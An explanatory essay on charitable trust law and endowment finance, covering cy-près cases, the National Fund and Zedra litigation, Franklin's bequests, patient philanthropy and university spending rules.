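English law also gives less weight to the founder's intention. If a charitable gift took effect and its purpose failed later, the money stays with charity whether or not the founder had a general charitable intention. That intention matters only when a gift fails at the outset. Even then, Wilde suggests that the courts could learn from how they treat private trusts whose purposes fail.

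The differences would matter to Marlow's trustees if only two tuberculosis patients remained, both in good public care. In England, the trustees could argue that others now adequately provide for the patients. In an American state with the code, they would have to show that spending £4,000 a year on two people was wasteful or impracticable. That seems right, but an opponent would have more to dispute. In a state with the traditional test, they might lose because the purpose is still possible with two patients.

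### Five founders and their terms

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to create a public sentiment that would "put an end to negro slavery in this country", and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. By the time Massachusetts's highest court decided *Jackson v. Phillips* in 1867, slavery had been abolished. The court found that Jackson had a wider aim of helping the people whom slavery had harmed. It approved using the larger sum to educate freed people in the South and the smaller sum to help poor black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery. His gift to campaign for women's rights failed because the court did not regard changing the law as a charitable purpose.

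This use of the money is about as faithful to a donor's intent as cy-près gets. Jackson plainly would not have wanted the money to go to his relatives once slavery was abolished. A campaign for black suffrage would arguably have been closer to his words, since he had asked for persuasion and not for schools.

Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, left a park to the city of Macon for its white women and children. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held that the park could not exclude black people, even though private trustees had replaced the city as trustee. Black residents asked the Georgia courts to use cy-près to delete the racial restriction. The courts refused, concluding that Bacon would not have wanted an integrated park because he had written that in social relations the races should be "forever separate". The land went to his heirs. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970) the US Supreme Court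 upheld this result, reasoning that closing the park deprived both races equally.

Bacon had wanted the park to be both public and white-only, and the Constitution no longer allowed both. The Georgia courts concluded that he cared more about keeping it white, and his own words make that plausible. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought that a park open to everybody came closer to Bacon's wishes than no park at all. His view also had some support, since Bacon had chosen to give the land to the city and not to his family. Under section 413 the heirs would have had to rebut the presumption of general intention, though Bacon's will would have given them good evidence. In 1973 Georgia's courts presumed a general intention themselves and used cy-près to remove a racial restriction from a scholarship fund.

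Stephen Girard's will raised the same issue. Girard, a Philadelphia merchant who died in 1831, left the city a fortune in trust for a boarding school for "poor white male orphans". In 1956 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the school's refusal to admit black boys. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year, because a city board ran the school and its discrimination therefore counted as discrimination by the state. The local court responded by appointing private trustees, who went on excluding black applicants. Federal courts stopped them, and the first black pupils entered in 1968.

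No judge used cy-près to open Girard College to black boys. The Pennsylvania courts replaced the school's trustee, which normally counts as administration, to preserve its restriction to white boys. Colorado's courts took a simpler route in 1969, using cy-près to open a very similar school, founded in 1899 for poor white orphan boys, to children of any colour. Admitting black boys to Girard College was right, although it was less faithful to the founder's plan than continuing to exclude them would have been. It broke one of his terms but kept the rest of the plan, a free school for poor orphans.

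The San Francisco Foundation managed Beryl Buck's gift to Marin County, and in 1984 it petitioned to spend part of the income in poorer counties around the bay. It argued that she could not have foreseen the enormous rise in the value of her stock, and that so rich a county could not use the money well. California's attorney general opposed the petition. After a long trial, the county's superior court refused it in 1986 because cy-près is not meant for making philanthropy more efficient. The foundation gave up the trust, and a new Marin Community Foundation took over. Some of the money went to institutes in Marin that worked on wider problems, such as ageing.

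The court kept strictly to Buck's terms, regardless of the effect on those poorer counties. Allowing cy-près when a purpose had become "wasteful" might not have changed the outcome. Buck had allowed any charitable purpose in the county, so her trustees could always find something else to pay for. To prove waste, they would have had to show that the money far exceeded what Marin could sensibly use, which was roughly the argument the judge had rejected.

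Albert Barnes left more specific instructions than any of the others. He set up his foundation in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, in 1922 to teach people about art, and ordered that after his death the paintings stay exactly where he had hung them. By 2002 the foundation was short of money, and its trustees asked to move the collection to central Philadelphia, where three large foundations had offered to help raise $150 million. A Pennsylvania judge approved the move in 2004, and the new gallery opened in 2012 with rooms that copy the old arrangement.

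The judge relied on equitable deviation, treating the building's location as a means to Barnes's educational purpose. The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether Barnes, who despised Philadelphia's art establishment, would rather have seen the foundation fail than move downtown. The foundation kept its teaching and the arrangement of its pictures, but not its location. How badly this betrayed Barnes's wishes depends on how much the location mattered to him, the kind of question cy-près would have required the judge to answer.

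### Two centuries of published decisions

These five cases are famous because they were difficult or unusual. Ryan's study is the best attempt so far to examine ordinary cases. Ryan and five research assistants searched the legal database Westlaw and found 1,561 cases. They removed procedural rulings, cases about trusts for private individuals, opinions with too little detail, and class actions, in which "cy-près" refers to the unclaimed part of a settlement. That left just over 1,300 decisions from 1820 to 2019.

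For each one they recorded the decade, the type of trust, whether it had a gift over, whether somebody had a private interest before the charity did, and whether the court used cy-près to change the trust. A trust could count as more than one type, so a scholarship for white students was both educational and racially restricted.

Ryan's study uses 1,234 of the cases to estimate how each feature changed the odds that a court would grant cy-près. It does not report the overall share of cases in which courts did so. Ryan describes the results as percentages of likelihood, which makes them sound larger than they are. The table converts them to probabilities for a trust that would otherwise have had an even chance.

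| Feature of the trust | Odds of cy-près multiplied by | Chance, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gift over, or return to the founder's side | 0.17 | 15% |
| Private or business purpose first | 0.47 | 32% |
| General public purpose | 1.36 | 58% |
| Educational purpose | 1.76 | 64% |
| Medical purpose | 2.00 | 67% |

A gift over has by far the largest effect, which is reassuring for founders because it suggests that judges usually obey those who have planned for failure. Ryan suggests that schools and hospitals may succeed because judges think these institutions do the most good, or because their founders had better lawyers, but the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

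Religious, cemetery, art and racially restricted trusts showed no clear difference. But the average for religious trusts may hide a bias. In a related study, *Nearer to Thee*, Ryan found that courts treated trusts for Catholic churches and charities as less worthy of rescue than other religious trusts, all else equal.

Courts also became more likely to use cy-près over time. Ryan puts the increase at 1.4% per decade, but this looks like an error. The regression's other numbers make sense only if the variable was the calendar year. In that case, the odds rose by about 1.4% a year, or 15% a decade, and roughly quadrupled over a century. Part of that rise must have come from courts gaining the power to use cy-près rather than from judges using it more generously. Ryan dates the doctrine's heyday to about 1940–1970 and finds fewer petitions and grants since then, so the rise has not been steady.

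Published opinions are also a selected sample. When nobody opposes a petition, a trial judge can approve it without writing an opinion that reaches a database, so the study probably misses many easy grants. It also misses trustees who expected to lose and never petitioned. The first gap lowers the apparent success rate and the second raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The coding adds some noise because judges did not always label their decisions correctly. In 1969 a Kentucky court refused to apply cy-près to a school trust but, in Ryan's words, "essentially did so anyway".

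### Would a clearer standard help?

Trustees have little basis for predicting whether a court will help them. In 2014 a judge in Washington, D.C., hearing a petition from the Corcoran Gallery of Art, found no local case that defined "impracticable". Tait, who quotes the judge, notes that an American Bar Association committee had found wide variation in the standard in 1973. Lopez says that courts have reached opposite decisions on similar facts.

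Two cases about location show what he means. In 1960 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to alter a bequest for a lodge for West Point graduates on one particular lot, although West Point wanted to build elsewhere and the money would not cover the whole cost. In 2007 Iowa's highest court let the city of Storm Lake move a donor's fountain and garden because keeping them in place had become impracticable, even though the city had demolished the garden to make room for a development. If a charity can make a purpose impracticable through its own actions, the requirement of impracticability does not protect donors much.

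Some critics think that courts make it too hard to change a charity's purpose and so leave money stuck in useless funds. Others complain that judges have relaxed the test to suit their own view of the public good. Ryan worries that inconsistent rulings will make donors distrust the courts and give less. Waldeck doubts that donors think about the doctrine at all, since optimistic people may never imagine that their trust will need changing. Waldeck's view seems closer to how most people write wills, and Ryan's study did not measure giving.

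Reformers who want a looser doctrine reply that much of the inconsistency comes from making judges guess what a dead person would have wanted. Ronald Chester argued in the 1970s that the search for a general intention had halted progress, and the code's presumption largely meets his objection. Lopez would presume the opposite, that a founder cared only about the named purpose. He accepts that courts would then refuse more petitions, but expects clearer law and less litigation. His rule would be just as predictable as the code's, but when a founder left no evidence either way, it would often take money from charity and give it to distant heirs whom the founder may never have met.

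The reformers' default is therefore better, but it settles only the question of intention. Judges must still decide what "impracticable" means, and the added term "wasteful" is also open to dispute. Tait proposes to define impracticability by borrowing from contract law, where promises carry weight, and from property law, where the productive use of assets matters.

Ryan's follow-up study also found, awkwardly for the reformers, that courts in states that had adopted the code were roughly half as likely to apply the right doctrine and more than twice as likely to apply the wrong one. Ryan partly blames a neighbouring section, which lets judges use deviation to change who benefits from a private trust and may have encouraged them to do the same to charities. The evidence is still thin, because the code dates only from 2000. It also depends on how Ryan sorted terms into purpose and administration,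 and reasonable people could sort them differently, as the judge in the Barnes case shows.

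## Letting a fund grow until its purpose can be met

If a founder's money is not yet enough for its purpose, she can order the trustees to reinvest the income until it is. Lawyers call this accumulation. The National Fund, a British charity set up in 1928 to pay off the entire national debt, accumulated its income for about 97 years before the courts put a stop to it.

### Gaspard Farrer's gift

The First World War raised Britain's debt from about £0.6 billion to more than £7 billion. The governments of the 1920s meant to repay it out of budget surpluses, so that the generation that fought the war would also pay for it. In 1927 Gaspard Farrer, a recently retired partner in the bank Barings, offered £500,000 to help. He insisted on anonymity, so the Treasury official who took the offer to Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, could not say who had made it.

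Farrer could have cancelled £500,000 of debt at once, since the National Debt Commissioners had kept an account for such gifts since 1823. He waited because he hoped to attract other donors. The Court of Appeal's judgment on the fund, *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General* (Lewison, 2023), quotes the official's explanation that "the ocular demonstration of a growing fund" would draw far more support than news of debt already cancelled.

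Under the deed of 9 January 1928, Barings had to reinvest all the income until the fund could clear the debt, alone or with other money then available, and then pay the fund to the Commissioners. If "national exigencies" required it, Barings could hand over part of the fund early, but it had to keep a substantial part for clearing the debt.

Few people followed Farrer's example. Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935, left the fund more than £400,000, and the Southwold branch of the British Legion, a veterans' charity, sent £2 19s. Gifts to the fund stopped in the 1980s. Donations to the Commissioners' own account are also rare. According to the accountancy firm RSM, six donations in 2023–24 came to £698,687, the highest total in ten years.

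### Why the law limits accumulation

Farrer needed an Act of Parliament to make his gift, largely because of a London merchant named Peter Thellusson. When Thellusson died in 1797, he left his family comparatively small legacies and put most of his fortune in a trust. The fund was to accumulate until every son and grandson alive at his death had died, and then go to the senior male lines of the family. If those lines died out, the money would go to the Crown to relieve the national debt.

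Thellusson had kept within the rule against perpetuities, so the courts upheld the will. People calculated that the trust would grow to many millions of pounds, and Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800. The Act limited accumulation in later trusts to one of a few periods, such as the founder's life or 21 years after his death. Thellusson's own trust ran until 1856. By then, lawsuits and poor management had consumed so much of the growth that his heirs received little more than he had left.

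The fear that one family would own a dangerous share of the country therefore looks exaggerated in hindsight. A better objection is that accumulation denies the income to everyone living during the wait, on the orders of someone who can no longer reconsider. This objection is strongest for charities, because a charity could accumulate forever without helping anyone, while a private trust's money must eventually go to people. For this reason, the 21-year limit in the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 applies to charities but not to new private trusts.

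Farrer's lawyers also feared that the Commissioners could take the money at once under *Saunders v Vautier*, the 1841 case that established beneficiaries' right to end a trust early. Officials worried that private trustees investing so large a sum might distort financial markets. Parliament dealt with these problems in a special Act of 1927, which allowed funds for reducing the national debt to accumulate for as long as their founders wished, unless the Treasury refused the gift within three months (Zacaroli, 2020, *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*).

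While the bill was going through, Parliament considered limiting the wait to a fixed period, such as 100 years, but decided against it. Such a limit would have forced somebody to review Farrer's plan by 2028. Without a limit, the fund could have gone on growing indefinitely while its goal became harder to reach.

### What the fund could pay for by 2022

By January 2022 the fund held about £600 million. Growing from £500,000 to that sum in 94 years takes about 7.8% a year, but this figure overstates the investment return because it counts later gifts as growth. Treating Dalziel's bequest as £400,000 added in 1935 lowers the estimate to about 7.4%.

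Over the same period the debt grew from £7.6 billion to £2,277.6 billion, about 6.3% a year. The fund's value therefore rose only from 0.007% to 0.026% of the debt. If both had kept growing at those rates, the fund would have taken about another 560 years to equal the debt.

The economists who gave evidence to the court agreed that in 1928 people could reasonably have expected Farrer's plan to work. Past returns looked higher then, and the government was committed to shrinking the debt. Had the debt stayed at its 1928 level, the £600 million would have covered nearly 8% of it, and at 7.8% a year the fund would have matched it in the 2050s. But another world war began in 1939, and after it governments mostly stopped trying to pay the debt down. By 2020 the same economists put the fund's chance of ever clearing the debt at "vanishingly small".

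Farrer's target depended on how much future governments borrowed, which his trustees could not influence. He would have needed to set a fixed sum in pounds, or a date, to be confident that the wait would end.

The custody worked well. *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd*, by the barristers' chambers Serle Court, reports that Barclays took over as trustee after Barings collapsed, and later sold its trust business to Zedra. The money survived because it had never been part of Barings' own property. But since 1986 the trustee's fee had been a percentage of the fund's value, so each trustee had a financial reason to let the accumulation continue. The attorney general, not the trustee, applied to the High Court in 2018 to change the terms.

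### The Treasury or the charities

Descendants of Farrer's sisters argued that the money should go back to the donors' estates. They said the gift to charity would begin only when the fund could clear the debt, and that this would never happen. Mr Justice Zacaroli rejected this argument in 2020, partly because the deed used words of timing, such as "until" and "then", rather than words of condition, such as "if".

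He relied on an 1872 case, *Chamberlayne v Brockett*, in which a woman had left money for almshouses to be built as soon as somebody gave land for them. The appeal court upheld her gift because she had devoted the money to charity at her death and only the spending had to wait. A founder who wants a charity to wait for an uncertain event should therefore make the gift immediately and postpone only its use.

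The attorney general had argued that the fund's purpose was only to reduce the debt, which would have made the waiting administrative. Zacaroli held that the main purpose was to clear the debt completely and that accumulation was essential to it. He distinguished the case from one in which a donor had ordered trustees to distribute everything within ten years of his death and the court had treated that deadline as administrative. An English court may therefore find it easier to remove a deadline for spending than an order to wait, which matters to founders who favour closing dates.

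Because the fund could no longer achieve its main purpose, the court could redirect it under cy-près. The attorney general proposed changing one clause to set January 2022 as the date for handing over the money. Zedra, the trustee, wanted to move the money to a new company that could support any charitable purpose in the United Kingdom. Its expert, Sir Stephen Bubb, preferred to make the company a "wholesaler" that would give grants and loans through existing charities.

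Zedra had a much stronger argument about usefulness. Its barrister called the scheme to pay the money to the Treasury "a futile, symbolic gesture". Martin Ellison, an Oxford economist, calculated that the payment would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to spend an extra £1.19 on each primary school pupil or to cut value added tax from 20% to 19.9997%. The government expected to borrow £183 billion that year, so the whole fund would cover little more than one day's borrowing.

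Zacaroli chose it anyway. He accepted that Zedra's scheme could do a great deal of good, but held that the spirit of the gift and closeness to its original purpose outweighed this. He also pointed out that nobody would call the Southwold branch's £2 19s worthless, although it had practically no effect on any citizen. This comparison is weak because the Southwold donors had asked for that tiny reduction in the debt, and no court had to choose it over a more useful alternative.

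Zedra wanted to appeal and to pay for it out of the fund. The attorney general objected that Zedra had a conflict of interest, since it earned fees from the fund and could also benefit from its own scheme. In *H.M. Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited*, Zacaroli (2023) found it unnecessary to decide this point and allowed the spending. But Zedra had already spent more than £180,000 preparing for an appeal, so he let it spend only another £25,000 on asking the Court of Appeal for permission.

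The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in November 2023, although Lord Justice Lewison doubted some of the lower court's reasoning. Zacaroli had thought that a gift to the nation was charitable only if it went towards the debt, but Lewison cited a 1932 case in which the court upheld as charitable a man's gift of his estate to "my country England". Lewison also agreed that, in the abstract, a negligible reduction in the debt could not be called effective. But the judges had to find a suitable purpose for this particular trust, not the best use of £600 million. Farrer had allowed the trustee to reduce the debt in an emergency, so the Treasury scheme made his secondary purpose the main one. He had also always intended the fund to be absorbed into the government's accounts, and had never wanted a permanent endowment for charity.

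Suella Braverman, the attorney general at the time of the 2022 ruling, told the Law Gazette that "a donor's wishes must be respected". New Square Chambers' *No new mega-fund for charity* (2022) described the result as apparently correct, though charities were disappointed. The ruling was probably right as a reading of the statute, but it left Farrer's fund making a small reduction in the debt, which he had declined to do in 1928.

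Waiting also gained less than the fund's growth from £500,000 to £600 million suggests. If Farrer had cancelled £500,000 of debt in 1928, the government could have used the interest it saved each year to cancel more debt, so the savings would also have compounded, at the government's borrowing rate. Waiting added only the difference between that rate and the return on the fund's investments.

The Commissioners for the Reduction of the National Debt recorded £585.1 million of donations in 2024–25 in their *CRND receipts and payments accounts* (2026). They spent most of this on gilts (British government bonds) due in 2025. They let these gilts mature and bought others due in 2027, although Kumar (2025) had reported in *Here's why millions could be erased from UK's debt pile* that they would cancel the 2025 gilts before maturity.

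A first £21.8 million of gilts was cancelled in July 2025, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Cancellation of Two Gilts Held in the Donations and Bequests Account* (2025). The office's *Cancellation of Gilt Held in the Donations and Bequests Account* (2026) set the cancellation of another £607.4 million for 9 January 2026, exactly 98 years after Farrer's deed. The office attributed the money only to "a donation", but GB News' *UK turns to 100-year-old fund to pay off £607million of national debt* and Proto Thema (2026) identified it as the National Fund. The two cancellations came to about 0.022% of the £2,850 billion debt portfolio shown in the office's *Quarterly Review* (2025).

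### Franklin's dates and Walker's target

Benjamin Franklin avoided Farrer's main mistake by setting dates for spending the money. In a 1789 addition to his will, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship and could find two people to guarantee the loan. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend the remaining £31,000 for a second century, growing it to £4,061,000 by his calculation.

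Franklin's sums were correct, but he assumed that the cities would always find borrowers and that the borrowers would always repay. Some defaulted, and fewer young men qualified for loans as apprenticeships declined. Boston moved much of its money into other investments and had about $391,000 after the first century, while Philadelphia had about $90,000. Boston used its first payout to help start a trade school, and Philadelphia's went towards the Franklin Institute, a science museum. When the second century ended around 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million. Franklin had calculated that each would hold the equivalent of about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

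Franklin specified who would decide how to use the final payout, but he didn't set a purpose for it. He left about a quarter of each fund to the city and the rest to the state government, "not presuming to carry my views farther", as he put it. Philadelphia chose to spend its share on scholarships. In Boston, the money went to the trade school after a long dispute.

Franklin's funds fell far short of his forecast but were still useful, because the cities could spend whatever was there when the date came. Before then, the funds also provided loans to craftsmen and helped pay for Boston's school in the early twentieth century. Farrer's fund could provide no similar help while it grew unless its trustee declared a national emergency.

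Charles Walker, the Texan who wanted to give every adult American a million dollars, made Farrer's mistake on a larger scale. His handwritten will, reproduced in CALI's casebook, put his executor in charge until the fund reached $15 million. Starting from the $1 million he assumed, that would take about 46 years at 6%. The US Treasury would then manage the money for the remaining 300 years, with the president, the vice-president and the speaker of the House as permanent trustees. Walker could not have stopped a later Congress from spending it on something else.

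Inflation would also have defeated his plan. If prices rose by 3% a year, a million dollars after 346 years would buy about what $36 buys at the start. The appeals court ruled that the fund was not charitable and sent the case back for a judge to consider reshaping it to fit the rule against perpetuities while still enriching the American public. That looks close to impossible, because $1 million in a trust that must end after about a century would grow to only about $339 million, less than two dollars for each adult American alive when Walker died.

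### The argument for patience

The economist Philip Trammell makes the modern case for waiting in his work on what he calls patient philanthropy. Most people prefer to have a benefit sooner simply because it is sooner, and interest partly compensates savers for the delay. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live does not mind the delay, but she earns the same interest. Less patient donors and governments are already paying for many of today's needs. If she invests, she may be able to help many more people later, and she may know better how to help them.

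Suppose Edith Marlow's trustees can treat one tuberculosis patient for £1,000. If they instead invest the £1,000 and earn 5% a year above inflation for fifty years, they will have about £11,500 in today's money, enough to treat eleven patients at the same cost per patient.

The cost may not stay the same, though. Doctors' pay tends to rise as a country grows richer, and the cheapest cases to treat may already have been treated by then. The benefits of early help can also compound. A patient cured today may work for forty years, support her children and avoid infecting her neighbours. Waiting makes sense only if the fund grows faster than the rising cost of doing good and the continuing benefits of early help combined. That might be true for medical research that nobody yet knows how to do, but seems much less likely for an infectious disease with a cheap cure.

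In 2021 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched a Patient Philanthropy Fund on this principle. The fund can invest for decades or centuries, but its managers may spend earlier if they find an unusually good opportunity. That discretion makes it much more flexible than Farrer's deed, but it also means donors must rely on the judgement of future managers, some of them not yet born.

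### The chance of losing the fund

A patient donor must also consider that the fund may not last. A government could seize it, trustees could mismanage it, or its purpose could become impossible. A simple model combines all these dangers into one yearly risk, *h*. If the fund earns a return *r* after inflation, it will have multiplied by e^(*rT*) after *T* years, provided it survives. The chance that it survives is e^(−*hT*). Multiplying the two gives the expected multiple:

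e^((*r* − *h*)*T*)

Suppose Marlow's £100,000 earns 5% a year for a century, with a 2% risk each year that it is all lost to her purpose. The expected multiple is e³, or about 20, so on average she would leave the town £2 million. But about 86% of donors who made her choice would leave nothing for their purpose, and the other 14% would each leave nearly £15 million.

The result depends heavily on *h*, as these figures for a 5% return over 100 years show.

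| Yearly risk | Chance the fund lasts | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 90 |
| 1% | 37% | 55 |
| 2% | 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.7% | 1 |

At a risk of 2%, someone who cares only about the average should still wait. But a town with no other way to pay for a clinic might reasonably prefer a smaller sum it can count on. If Marlow divided her money among ten funds with independent risks, the chance that at least one survived would rise from 14% to 77%, and the expected total would stay the same. In practice, a war or a change in the law could destroy several at once.

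If the cost of a purpose keeps rising, that growth must also be subtracted from the return. The National Fund grew only about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the debt, even counting later gifts as growth. At any yearly risk above 1.5%, waiting longer would have reduced the share of the debt that Farrer could expect his trustees to pay off.

The model also oddly implies that if *r* stays above *h*, the donor should never spend anything, because waiting another year always raises the expected total. A sensible plan therefore needs some other reason to stop waiting, such as reaching a fixed date or the point when good opportunities start to disappear.

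The best-known published figures cover only part of *h*. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed in its modelling a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity would die out, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord judged the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years to be one in six, or about 0.18% a year. Neither figure includes confiscation, bad management or a change of purpose, which are much more likely ways for a particular fund to fail.

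The survival of Franklin's two funds is an unreliable guide to *h*. Each lasted 200 years, and there would have been less than a 5% chance of both surviving that long if *h* had been above 0.75%, but people remember these funds because they survived. A bequest that a dishonest treasurer emptied in 1820 would probably have left little trace. As with drift from founders' purposes, a sound estimate would need a sample that includes defunct funds. It would also depend on what counts as a loss, since the National Fund kept its money throughout and still failed in its main purpose.

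## Spending rules in perpetual endowments

Unlike Gaspard Farrer's trustees, who could put off spending until their fund reached its target, the trustees of a perpetual endowment must decide every year how much to spend. American universities have the best-documented rules for this. Since 2025 Harvard, the richest of them, has faced an emergency that is testing how much its endowment can help.

### Thousands of gifts in one pool

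A university endowment consists of many separate gifts that the university invests together. Harvard's has more than 14,000. Each gift holds units in the pool, much as a saver holds units in a mutual fund, and receives its share of the yearly payout. Suppose Edith Marlow had given her £100,000 to a university to support nursing students. Her gift would hold one ten-thousandth of a £1 billion pool, and a 5% payout would provide £5,000 a year for scholarships.

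Her gift requires the university to keep the capital invested and to spend the payout only on nursing students. Universities also add their own savings and unrestricted gifts to the pool, and they could spend this "quasi-endowment" whenever they chose. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes all endowment funds as restricted at least in that the capital must stay invested, which is true of gifts like Marlow's but not of quasi-endowments.

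It is usually the smaller part. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, cites a survey in which it averaged 34% of the total in 1985. At Amherst College it was 26%, according to the college's 2021–22 tax return, which Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Endowment Spending Rules*. Managers may also have more freedom than they think. Hansmann also cites a survey from the late 1960s, which found that 22% of the capital a typical university classed as restricted was in fact unrestricted.

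Restrictions on purpose constrain the university less than they appear to if it would have paid for the purpose anyway. If it already spent £5,000 of tuition income on nursing scholarships, it could use Marlow's money for them and move its own £5,000 to the library. But once restricted gifts exceed what it would have spent on their purposes, it cannot redirect the excess. Blonigen and Lee (2026), in *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*, report that Harvard had an operating surplus of $100 million in the year to June 2026 but a deficit of $78.7 million in unrestricted funds. Its restricted funds must therefore have run a surplus of about $179 million, which Harvard could not simply move to cover the deficit.

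### Tobin's principle

In 1974 the Yale economist James Tobin described the trustees of a university endowment as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". They assume that the university is immortal and try to treat all its generations equally, so they spend only as much as they could keep spending forever. They may spend more after new gifts arrive, but not in expectation of them.

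The sustainable payout follows from this. Let *R* be the yearly return on the fund, *s* the share of it spent and *g* the yearly growth in the university's costs. The fund grows by *R* − *s*, and it must grow as fast as costs if it is to go on paying for the same activities:

*R* − *s* = *g*, so *s* = *R* − *g*

If the fund earns 8% a year and the university's costs rise by 3%, the university can spend 5%. This equals the real return minus the growth of costs above inflation. University costs tend to rise faster than other prices, so a fund that only keeps up with inflation loses ground. If general prices rise by 2% and the trustees spend 6%, the fund keeps up with inflation, but after fifty years it pays for only 61% of what it once did.

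Avery and colleagues studied the tax returns of 187 well-endowed private colleges from 2008 to 2022. Investments returned an average of 7.3% a year and an index of college costs rose by 2.5%, so the sustainable payout by Tobin's standard was about 4.8%. The colleges took out slightly more, 5.1%, including the cost of running the funds. Their endowments still grew because new gifts added another 3.3% a year. The colleges probably overspent by more than this, because an average of yearly returns overstates growth. For example, a fund that loses 25% one year and gains 25% the next has an average return of zero but is down about 6%.

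Trustees also have to guess *R* in advance. Campbell and Martin (2021) calculate that an investor who holds risky assets can sustainably spend a share of wealth each year that is considerably higher than the riskless interest rate. This gives trustees who want to spend more a reason to take more risk. Campbell's slides *Sustainable Spending and Portfolio Choice* (2022) find that this incentive is stronger when real interest rates are already low. A spending rule meant to protect future students can therefore expose them to larger losses.

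### Smoothing the payout

A university that always spent 5% of its fund's current value would have to cut that spending by a quarter whenever the fund fell by a quarter. It has promised its professors tenure and its students a four-year degree, so most universities use a formula that spreads the change over several years. According to a survey that Avery and colleagues cite, about three-quarters apply a fixed rate to an average of past values, usually over three years. Another 12–15%, among them the largest endowments, use a hybrid that Stanford introduced and Yale made well known:

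spending = 80% × last year's spending, raised by inflation + 20% × target rate × market value

Suppose a university spent 50 last year, inflation is 2% and the target is 5%. The endowment has just fallen from 1,000 to 750. The first part of the formula gives 0.8 × 50 × 1.02 = 40.8, and the second gives 0.2 × 0.05 × 750 = 7.5, so the university spends 48.3. (Yale's own version uses an earlier market value and applies inflation to the whole sum, which changes the result only slightly.)

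| Rule | Spending after the fall | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of current value | 37.5 | −25% |
| 5% of three-year average (1,000, 1,000, 750) | 45.8 | −8% |
| Yale-type hybrid | 48.3 | −3% |

The hybrid rule protects the budget at the fund's expense, because spending of 48.3 is 6.4% of an endowment of 750. This does little harm if markets recover quickly. If the endowment stays at 750, the formula takes between three and four years to make even half of the necessary cut, and the university meanwhile spends capital that Tobin's trustees would have kept for later students.

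These rules are precise, but universities often change them. Avery and colleagues describe a study of universities' reported policies from 2003 to 2011. Only half of the universities kept the same rule throughout, and in an average year a quarter changed their approach or target rate.

Avery and colleagues also tried to work out each college's rule from its tax returns. A hybrid formula predicted the final size of the endowment to within 10% for 83% of the colleges, but the test was lenient. The simulation used each college's actual rates of return and giving, so a college could depart from its formula by three-quarters of a percentage point every year and still pass.

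### What the law requires

For decades most American states limited payouts from restricted gifts under a model law of 1972. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, explain that the law let a university spend a gift's investment gains, if this was prudent, as long as the gift kept its original dollar value. If Marlow's £100,000 had grown to £103,000, an American university could have spent the £3,000 gain. If the fund had fallen to £95,000, the university could have spent none of the capital.

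That rule protected a gift's original dollar value without adjusting for inflation, so it protected old gifts poorly and stopped payouts from recent ones after a crash. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act of 2006, which 43 states had adopted by 2012, replaced it with a general duty of prudence. Boards must consider factors such as inflation, the fund's purpose and the institution's other resources, and may spend from a gift that has fallen below its original value. States can add a clause under which spending more than 7% of a fund's average value in one year is presumed imprudent.

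*Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015) models 7% as a firm ceiling on spending and finds that it stops an endowment from being an effective buffer for universities that value their own projects. This probably overstates the law's effect, because the clause is only a presumption, which a board could try to rebut by pointing to an emergency, and it does not apply in states that left it out.

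Private foundations, by contrast, must spend at least 5% of their investment assets each year under federal tax law. By Tobin's formula, a foundation whose costs rise by 3% a year needs an 8% return to sustain this spending forever, so the law gradually shrinks foundations that earn less. Universities have no such minimum, although a national commission on philanthropy proposed one in 1977. Canada passed a law in 1976 requiring charities, including universities, to spend at least 80% of the tax-deductible donations they received each year, but later exempted gifts that donors had restricted to endowment.

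### Hansmann's challenge

Henry Hansmann, a Yale law professor, thought the debate about spending formulas had skipped the earlier question of why universities save so much. Companies usually borrow, and Japanese private universities did too. Yale, by contrast, owned its buildings and collections outright and also held investments of perhaps equal value.

Hansmann found Tobin's appeal to fairness especially weak. If the economy keeps growing, future students will be richer than today's, so a university that saves takes from the poorer group to help the richer. It would be fairer to borrow now and charge later students more. Hansmann accepted that saving might still do more good in total, since endowments had earned about 4% a year above inflation while income per person grew by about 2%. But he pointed out that this is an argument about efficiency, and that it ignores future gifts and the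 chance that the university itself will decline.

Tobin's formula gives the usual conclusion that faster cost growth means spending less today. Hansmann argued the reverse, that if education is going to become more expensive, a sensible buyer should buy more of it now. His argument works fairly well for research, which a university can do early, but badly for scholarships, because a university can't teach future students ahead of time.

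Hansmann took the idea of a financial buffer more seriously. He calculated that in 1986 Yale's endowment could have replaced all its federal money, about a quarter of its budget, for twenty years before running out. Unrestricted funds alone would have lasted about eight years. But Yale did not seem to use its endowment this way. Its budget stagnated during the 1970s, yet it withdrew on average only 2.2% a year more than it added in new gifts. Hansmann conceded that the stock market had done badly in that period and that it was a poor time to sell. Spending formulas also make an endowment less useful as a buffer, since they make the university cut its budget when its investments fall.

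He had similar doubts about independence. Harvard got 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature in the eighteenth century and began building an endowment when that money stopped. The endowment freed Harvard from politicians, but the Boston businessmen who paid for it came to dominate the university's administration.

Hansmann suspected that less principled motives explained much of the saving. Donors like to be remembered. Trustees mostly come from business, and they can measure the size of a fund more easily than the quality of teaching.

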